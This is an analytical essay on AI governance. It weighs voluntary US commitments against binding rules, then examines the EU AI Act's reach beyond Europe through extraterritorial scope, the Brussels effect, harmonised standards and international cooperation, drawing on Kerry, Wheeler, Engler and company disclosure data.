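Federal policy on the most advanced models remains voluntary. The executive order of June 2026 gives the government at most 30 days of early access to them and expressly rules out mandatory licensing. Tanner and colleagues note that it gives NIST only a consultative role, much less influence than Kerry had hoped for. On 29 September the heads of Google, Meta and Anthropic, among others, signed an accord with Trump that provides for internal controls and outside audits. "They understand that they have to self-police," Trump said, according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have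 signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

This record does not fit well with Kerry's expectation that shared practice would produce consensus, and consensus would produce law. The 2022 privacy bill had consensus, at least in committee, but it stalled, partly because Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, objected that it protected Californians less well than their own state's law. The dispute over which level of government should decide is still blocking bills four years later, and more experience with risk management will not settle it.

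### Wheeler's objection and Kerry's possible reply

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission who also writes for Brookings, thinks voluntary measures fail for a more basic reason. In Brookings' *The empty national AI policy framework* (2026), he and Bill Baer, a former head of antitrust enforcement at the Justice Department, argued that the harms of the internet era came from business decisions, with companies profiting from the exploitation of personal data and leaving society to deal with the consequences. The few firms that now control the leading AI models and the computing power behind them have the same incentives, and many are the same companies. Wheeler and Baer concluded that AI needs enforceable duties, penalties for breaking them and an expert federal agency. Wheeler made the same argument about the new accord, which lets companies decide how far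 their own oversight reaches, in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (October 2026).

Wheeler and Baer were criticizing the White House, but their reasoning also points to a weakness in Kerry's favourite precedent, NIST's cybersecurity advice. A company that neglects cybersecurity may lose its own money and secrets to hackers, so it has a selfish reason to follow that advice. A lender whose software wrongly rejects applicants from one neighbourhood loses a little business, but the applicants bear most of the harm. Advice that worked for cybersecurity may therefore do little to prevent this kind of harm.

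Voluntary commitments also have defenders. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, called the accord "in many ways a positive step", though one that leaves questions open. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the accord can work if it is backed by binding enforcement or federal oversight.

Kerry could reply that he never asked anyone to rely on voluntary measures for the rejected applicants. The privacy bill he supported would have banned discriminatory uses of their data and let the FTC enforce the ban. He could add that NIST's framework differs from the accord because the public could comment on drafts and the regulated companies did not set its terms alone. Wheeler's position is also nearer to Kerry's than it looks, since both would build law on shared standards, though Wheeler would add the enforcement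 now. In Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), Wheeler recommended accepting the AI companies' offer to set common standards, provided that governments and civil society take part and someone can enforce the results.

That reply is convincing for lending and hiring, where the harm is familiar, but weaker for the most advanced models, which Kerry and colleagues still described in February 2025 as poorly understood even by their developers. If poor understanding is a reason to delay binding rules, each new generation of models brings a new reason for delay, and Kerry has not said how much understanding would be enough. But some duties do not require that understanding. A developer can report a serious incident, as California now requires, without knowing exactly why the model failed, and the reports help others find out. Kerry made a similar point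 in July 2023, when he argued that compulsory transparency about algorithms could inform the debate over generative AI.

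## The Act's reach beyond Europe: the Brussels effect, standards and cooperation

An American company that does business in Europe may have to follow the AI Act, whatever Congress decides. Many EU policymakers also hoped the law would change what companies do in places where it has no legal force. People who discuss this influence often fail to distinguish between the Act's legal reach over foreign companies, companies' choices to apply EU rules worldwide, and other governments' decisions to copy the law. If a company obeys the Act only to sell in Europe, its compliance is not evidence that the rules are spreading.

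Under Article 2, the Act covers any provider that puts an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it has its headquarters, and any deployer located in the EU. It also covers providers and deployers elsewhere if someone in the EU uses the system's output. For example, if a recruitment firm in Ohio uses AI to rank job applicants for a carmaker in Munich, the Act applies because the carmaker uses the ranking in Germany, even if the firm has no European office and runs the software on its own servers. The Act does not apply if the firm ranks applicants for a factory in Cleveland, even if some of them are German. A recital limits the rule on output to output that the company intends for use in the EU. Even so, National Law Review's *Extraterritorial Scope of the EU AI Act* (2026) advises companies with no direct dealings in Europe to check whether they fall under the Act,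 including through their vendors' AI.

The Act's legal reach does not guarantee compliance. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, from August 2026, found the training-data summary that the Act requires from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax, although DeepSeek, Alibaba and several other Chinese companies had recently released models. Some summaries may not be due yet, since developers have longer to comply for older models.

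In 2012 the legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the EU's power to set rules for the world through the size of its market. Alex Engler, Kerry's co-author on the 2021 report, describes two forms of it in Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, written while the EU was still debating the proposal. In the de facto form, companies choose to follow EU rules everywhere. For example, many websites ask all visitors, not just Europeans, for consent to cookies because one process is simpler than two. In the de jure form, other governments pass similar laws, partly because multinationals that have already adapted to EU rules oppose laws that would conflict with their new processes.

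### The cost of diverging rules

If every country followed the EU, companies would face one set of rules. In October 2021 Kerry and colleagues worried that countries would instead regulate AI differently. They argued that a developer would then have to build a separate version of its model for each market. It might also have to collect and store data differently in each country, which would make the data less useful for future AI. Large companies have the engineers and lawyers to cope with this, but small ones often do not. They also considered firms that make one specialised component. A single product might combine a language model from Canada, video analysis from Japan and network analysis from France, but only if all three can meet the same rules.

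They drew their evidence from other industries, citing an estimate that regulatory differences cost the world's financial firms about $780 billion a year, or 5 to 10 percent of turnover, and hurt smaller firms more. They also noted that the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, seemed to have hurt Google's and Facebook's advertising revenue less than that of smaller companies.

Both examples are weaker than they look. The report credits the $780 billion figure to the OECD, but it comes from a survey of financial firms by the International Federation of Accountants and Business at OECD, an employers' group. The figure therefore rests on regulated companies' own reports of their costs. The GDPR's effect on small advertisers shows that strict rules burden small firms, not that differing rules do, because the GDPR replaced differing national rules with a single law.

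A company can also avoid building variants by following the strictest rules everywhere, but sometimes the rules would conflict. Suppose 90 percent of loan applicants in group A would repay and 80 percent in group B. In both groups, a company's software approves 90 percent of the people who would repay and 20 percent of those who would not. Its error rates are equal, but it approves 83 percent of group A and only 76 percent of group B. If one country required equal error rates and another required equal approval rates, a single version could satisfy both only if its approvals did not depend on how likely people were to repay. The Act prescribes neither test, but someone will have to decide how companies should measure bias, and countries may decide differently.

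To deal with such conflicts early, Kerry and colleagues asked the Forum's seven governments to consult one another before adopting rules at home (R1). They proposed a joint platform for regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials of new products, so that a developer might complete a trial in one country instead of several (R7). They called for cooperation on accountability, including common ways of auditing AI systems (R9). They wanted international standards to be developed in steps, as the technology matures and evidence accumulates (R11). They also wanted new trade rules for these standards (R13), because the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers covers only goods, and most AI standards will apply to services.

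They wrote that cooperation "should not be interpreted as complete global harmonization", because countries legitimately differ in their legal traditions, economies and priorities. They also thought governments could learn from one another's different approaches. Accepting these differences makes the programme more realistic, but some of the costs they described would remain.

Governments acted on some of this. The EU and the United States discussed AI in their Trade and Technology Council, set up in 2021, and agreed on definitions of 65 terms. But on 5 December 2022, the day the council issued a joint plan to cooperate on AI standards, the Commission published a draft request for European standards. Kerry later called the timing "jarring". The final Act does allow for shared auditing under Article 39, which lets assessment bodies outside the EU certify high-risk systems if their country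 has an agreement with the EU. This would help makers of medical devices more than makers of hiring software, who mostly assess their own systems.

### How standards give the United States a say

The Act requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" but does not specify how a supplier of lending software, for example, should do so. A harmonised standard can specify which errors to measure, on what data, and how to record the results. The Commission requests such standards from the European standards organisations, mainly CEN and CENELEC, whose joint committee JTC 21 handles AI. Experts draft the text, and national standards bodies vote on it. Companies that follow a standard are presumed to comply with the requirements it covers only after the Commission accepts it and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Companies may ignore the standard, but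 then have to prove compliance some other way. The Commission's request of May 2023 covered ten subjects, including data quality, logging, human oversight and cybersecurity.

American experts help to write international standards at ISO and the IEC, two global standards organisations, although no American official votes in the European Parliament or the Council. The two organisations' joint committee on AI has members from 59 countries. CEN and CENELEC have cooperation agreements with both organisations and often adopt their standards, sometimes with changes. Under the agreed text of the Act, those involved also had to take account of international standards that fit EU values and rights. Engler similarly concluded that the EU can require rules for AI in regulated products but will not write them alone.

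This influence has limits. Kerry pointed out that the subjects in the Commission's request largely overlap with work at ISO, the IEC and the engineers' association IEEE. But a standard can cover the same subject without meeting the Act's requirements. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, covers how an organisation manages its AI work as a whole, while the Act is concerned with whether a particular product endangers people, so a company could hold an ISO certificate and still sell software that breaks the law.

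In his March 2024 report, *Small Yards, Big Tents*, Kerry worried that the EU was shutting foreigners out of standard-setting. He objected to a December 2022 change in EU law that reserves decisions on harmonised standards for European national standards bodies. Companies, including American and Chinese ones, had been able to vote at ETSI, the European telecommunications standards institute. Kerry thought the change carried "the whiff" of protectionism. He also expected it to produce worse AI standards, since American and Chinese firms know the technology best. He accepted that concern about large companies' influence was reasonable, but he wanted to bring in more small firms and civil society groups instead of excluding anyone.

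Kerry is right about the expertise, but the case for giving foreign companies a vote is weaker. Following a harmonised standard is the easiest way to comply with the Act, so a company that votes on one helps set its own legal duties. Foreign companies can also contribute without a vote, and Kerry notes that some of them sit on the committees that do much of the drafting for CEN and CENELEC.

Kerry's other concern was the Commission's power to write "common specifications", its own technical rules, in place of standards. The 2021 proposal allowed this whenever the Commission considered the standards insufficient. Under the agreed text, it can do so only if the standards bodies refuse its request, miss the deadline, or produce standards that depart from the request or deal inadequately with fundamental rights. Kerry welcomed the narrower wording, but the power is still considerable. The standards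 bodies missed their original deadline of April 2025.

Kerry mainly asked Washington for money and staff. He wanted Congress to give NIST the 29 percent budget increase ($358.5 million) the administration had requested, and to fund a promised grant programme for taking part in international standards work. He asked the Internal Revenue Service to confirm that companies could claim research tax credits for this work, and Congress to extend the credits to meetings abroad. He proposed a separate division at NIST for AI, emerging technologies and standards, with its own associate director. He also advised the US and EU governments to concentrate on ISO and the IEC, whose standards can contribute to Europe's.

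These are sensible requests, because the main obstacle to participation is that the few available experts have little time. Kerry also warned the government not to obstruct their work. When the first Trump administration restricted exports to the Chinese company Huawei, Americans might have needed a licence under the rules to work with it on standards, which discouraged them from taking part. The Biden administration later revised the rules, but Forum participants still reported some uncertainty.

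By February 2025, Kerry and colleagues had made standards part of a broader argument against a single world regulator for AI. They compared AI governance to the internet, which has no central governing body and relies on many organisations to set its protocols. They argued that several overlapping bodies can respond faster to new technology, and that if one fails, others can carry on. They noted that the GDPR had served as a model for other countries' privacy laws, but did not predict whether the AI Act would do the same. They expected standards to bridge the differences between legal systems. This is plausible for testing methods, since governments with different laws can accept the same test, but less so for deciding what result is good enough, because governments may disagree and a loose network has no way to settle the matter.

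A participant in the Forum's April 2026 dialogue drew a similar distinction, according to the summary by Tanner and colleagues. The participant said that technical systems need to be interoperable, while laws need only be compatible, so countries can keep different policies. Others said that the burden of reconciling overlapping rules is heaviest for small organisations, much as the 2021 report had argued. The participants' worry about the Act's standards becoming a global benchmark bears on Kerry's advice to Washington, because if companies around the world adopt those standards, Americans who stayed out of the drafting will have to accept the result. Tanner and colleagues noted that JTC 21's first standard had won approval by July.

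### Is the Brussels effect real?

Engler predicted that the effect would be limited and would depend on how companies build and sell their systems. He expected a strong effect on AI in manufactured products such as medical devices, since running two production lines costs more than running one. He also expected a strong effect on international platforms such as LinkedIn. Its algorithms for recommending job candidates are trained on data from users worldwide, so the company would find it hard to follow EU rules only for Europeans. But a developer that builds separate hiring models for each employer could easily follow the Act in Europe and skip the expensive parts elsewhere. The same is true of loan scoring, where an American bank's software is trained on data from American borrowers. Website chatbots would probably tell all users that they are machines, because adding the notice costs almost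 nothing.

This account is persuasive because it explains why companies would behave differently. Engler wrote it before the Act had separate duties for general-purpose models, but his reasoning suggests a fairly strong effect on them. A developer usually trains a model once and sells it everywhere, and anyone in the United States can read a training-data summary published for the EU. But the developer can also keep a product out of Europe. Competition Policy International's *If the “Brussels effect” fades in tech markets* (2025) reports that technology companies were increasingly withholding services from Europeans and blaming EU law.

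Andrea Renda, who leads the Forum with Kerry and Meltzer, found in a March 2022 policy brief for FEPS, *Leveraging digital regulation for Strategic Autonomy*, that the Brussels effect exists but is exaggerated in public debate and could erode over the coming years. He concluded that the EU could not keep its leading role through regulation alone and would need to build coalitions. Engler likewise told the EU that setting a global standard was a poor reason to rush the law, and recommended more cooperation with other democracies.

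Kerry has made no forecast of his own. Like Engler and Renda, he prefers cooperation, but for a different reason. They doubted that the EU could set the world's rules alone. Kerry thinks that, at least on standards, it should not try, an objection that would hold even if the Brussels effect turned out to be strong.

The most detailed recent evidence on companies comes from the Thomson Reuters Foundation, which examined what 2,973 companies around the world disclose about their use of AI. Hajdari (2026), in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*, reports the headline result that 47 percent of the companies citing the Act have their headquarters outside the EU. The percentages sound more impressive than the numbers behind them:

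| Group | Share of the row above | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Companies in the sample | | 2,973 |
| Have an AI governance framework | 13% | 386 |
| Cite the AI Act in it | 53% | 205 |
| Have headquarters outside the EU | 47% | 96 |
| Have headquarters in the United States | 35% | 34 |

Non-EU companies that cite the Act make up about 3 percent of the sample, and American companies that cite it make up about 1 percent. The foundation says the effect "is not yet broad-based". It is clearest in information technology, where one in five of the American firms in the sample cites the Act.

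The study also cannot separate the Brussels effect from the Act's legal reach. The article's introduction says that nearly half of the companies citing the Act have no legal obligation to follow it, but the location of their headquarters does not establish this. Many of the American companies are technology and healthcare firms that sell in Europe, so the Act probably applies to part of their business. To show a Brussels effect, researchers would need to find that these companies follow the Act for customers in Ohio as well as in Germany. Companies can also cite the Act in a policy without following it, and only 12.4 percent of those in the sample require a person to review individual AI decisions. *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article in The Brussels Times, uses the same data to argue that the Act could become the global default, but concedes that "influence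 is not the same as impact".

Other governments have copied the Act less than EU officials hoped. Anda Bologa surveyed them for CEPA in 2025 and found only Canada and Brazil drafting similar frameworks, while Peru had passed two laws that resemble the EU's. But Canada's bill had lapsed that January, when Parliament's session ended. Brazil's had passed the Senate, but industry had already weakened some of its high-risk provisions. Norway was adopting the Act, as it does much EU law. Britain, Japan, Australia, New Zealand, Singapore and Switzerland preferred lighter or more targeted rules.

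South Korea's AI Basic Act shows how hard it is to say what counts as copying the EU. The law, passed in December 2024, uses the language of risk and transparency and has a category of "high-impact" systems. But it requires no outside audit before sale, and its fines stop at 30 million won (about 21,000 euros), while the EU's maximum is at least 35 million euros. Bologa's survey compares only national governments, so it leaves out the clearest American parallel, Colorado's AI law. As passed in 2024, that law had a high-risk category and separate duties for developers and deployers. It resembles the EU Act more closely than anything in federal law does, though this does not prove that Colorado copied the EU.

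Bologa and the scholars she cites blame the Act's complexity, its high costs before a product goes on sale, and the EU's decision to legislate before international talks had produced much agreement. Charles Mok, a researcher at Stanford University, instead emphasizes geopolitics in his 2025 essay *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?* He argues that the United States and China now compete through subsidies and export controls, and that many countries want their own AI models, trained on their own languages. The essay offers an explanation for a weaker effect but no new data to show that the effect has weakened. The explanation is plausible, though, because a government trying to build a national AI industry has less reason to adopt rules that its own companies find expensive.

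Even if the Brussels effect is weak, the United States might still have to take Europe into account. In *Beyond the ‘Brussels effect’*, Kamath and Teevan want the EU to write standards and open protocols with partners such as India, Brazil and Japan. If that happened without American participation, American companies could face shared rules in several large markets, and their government would have had little say in those rules.
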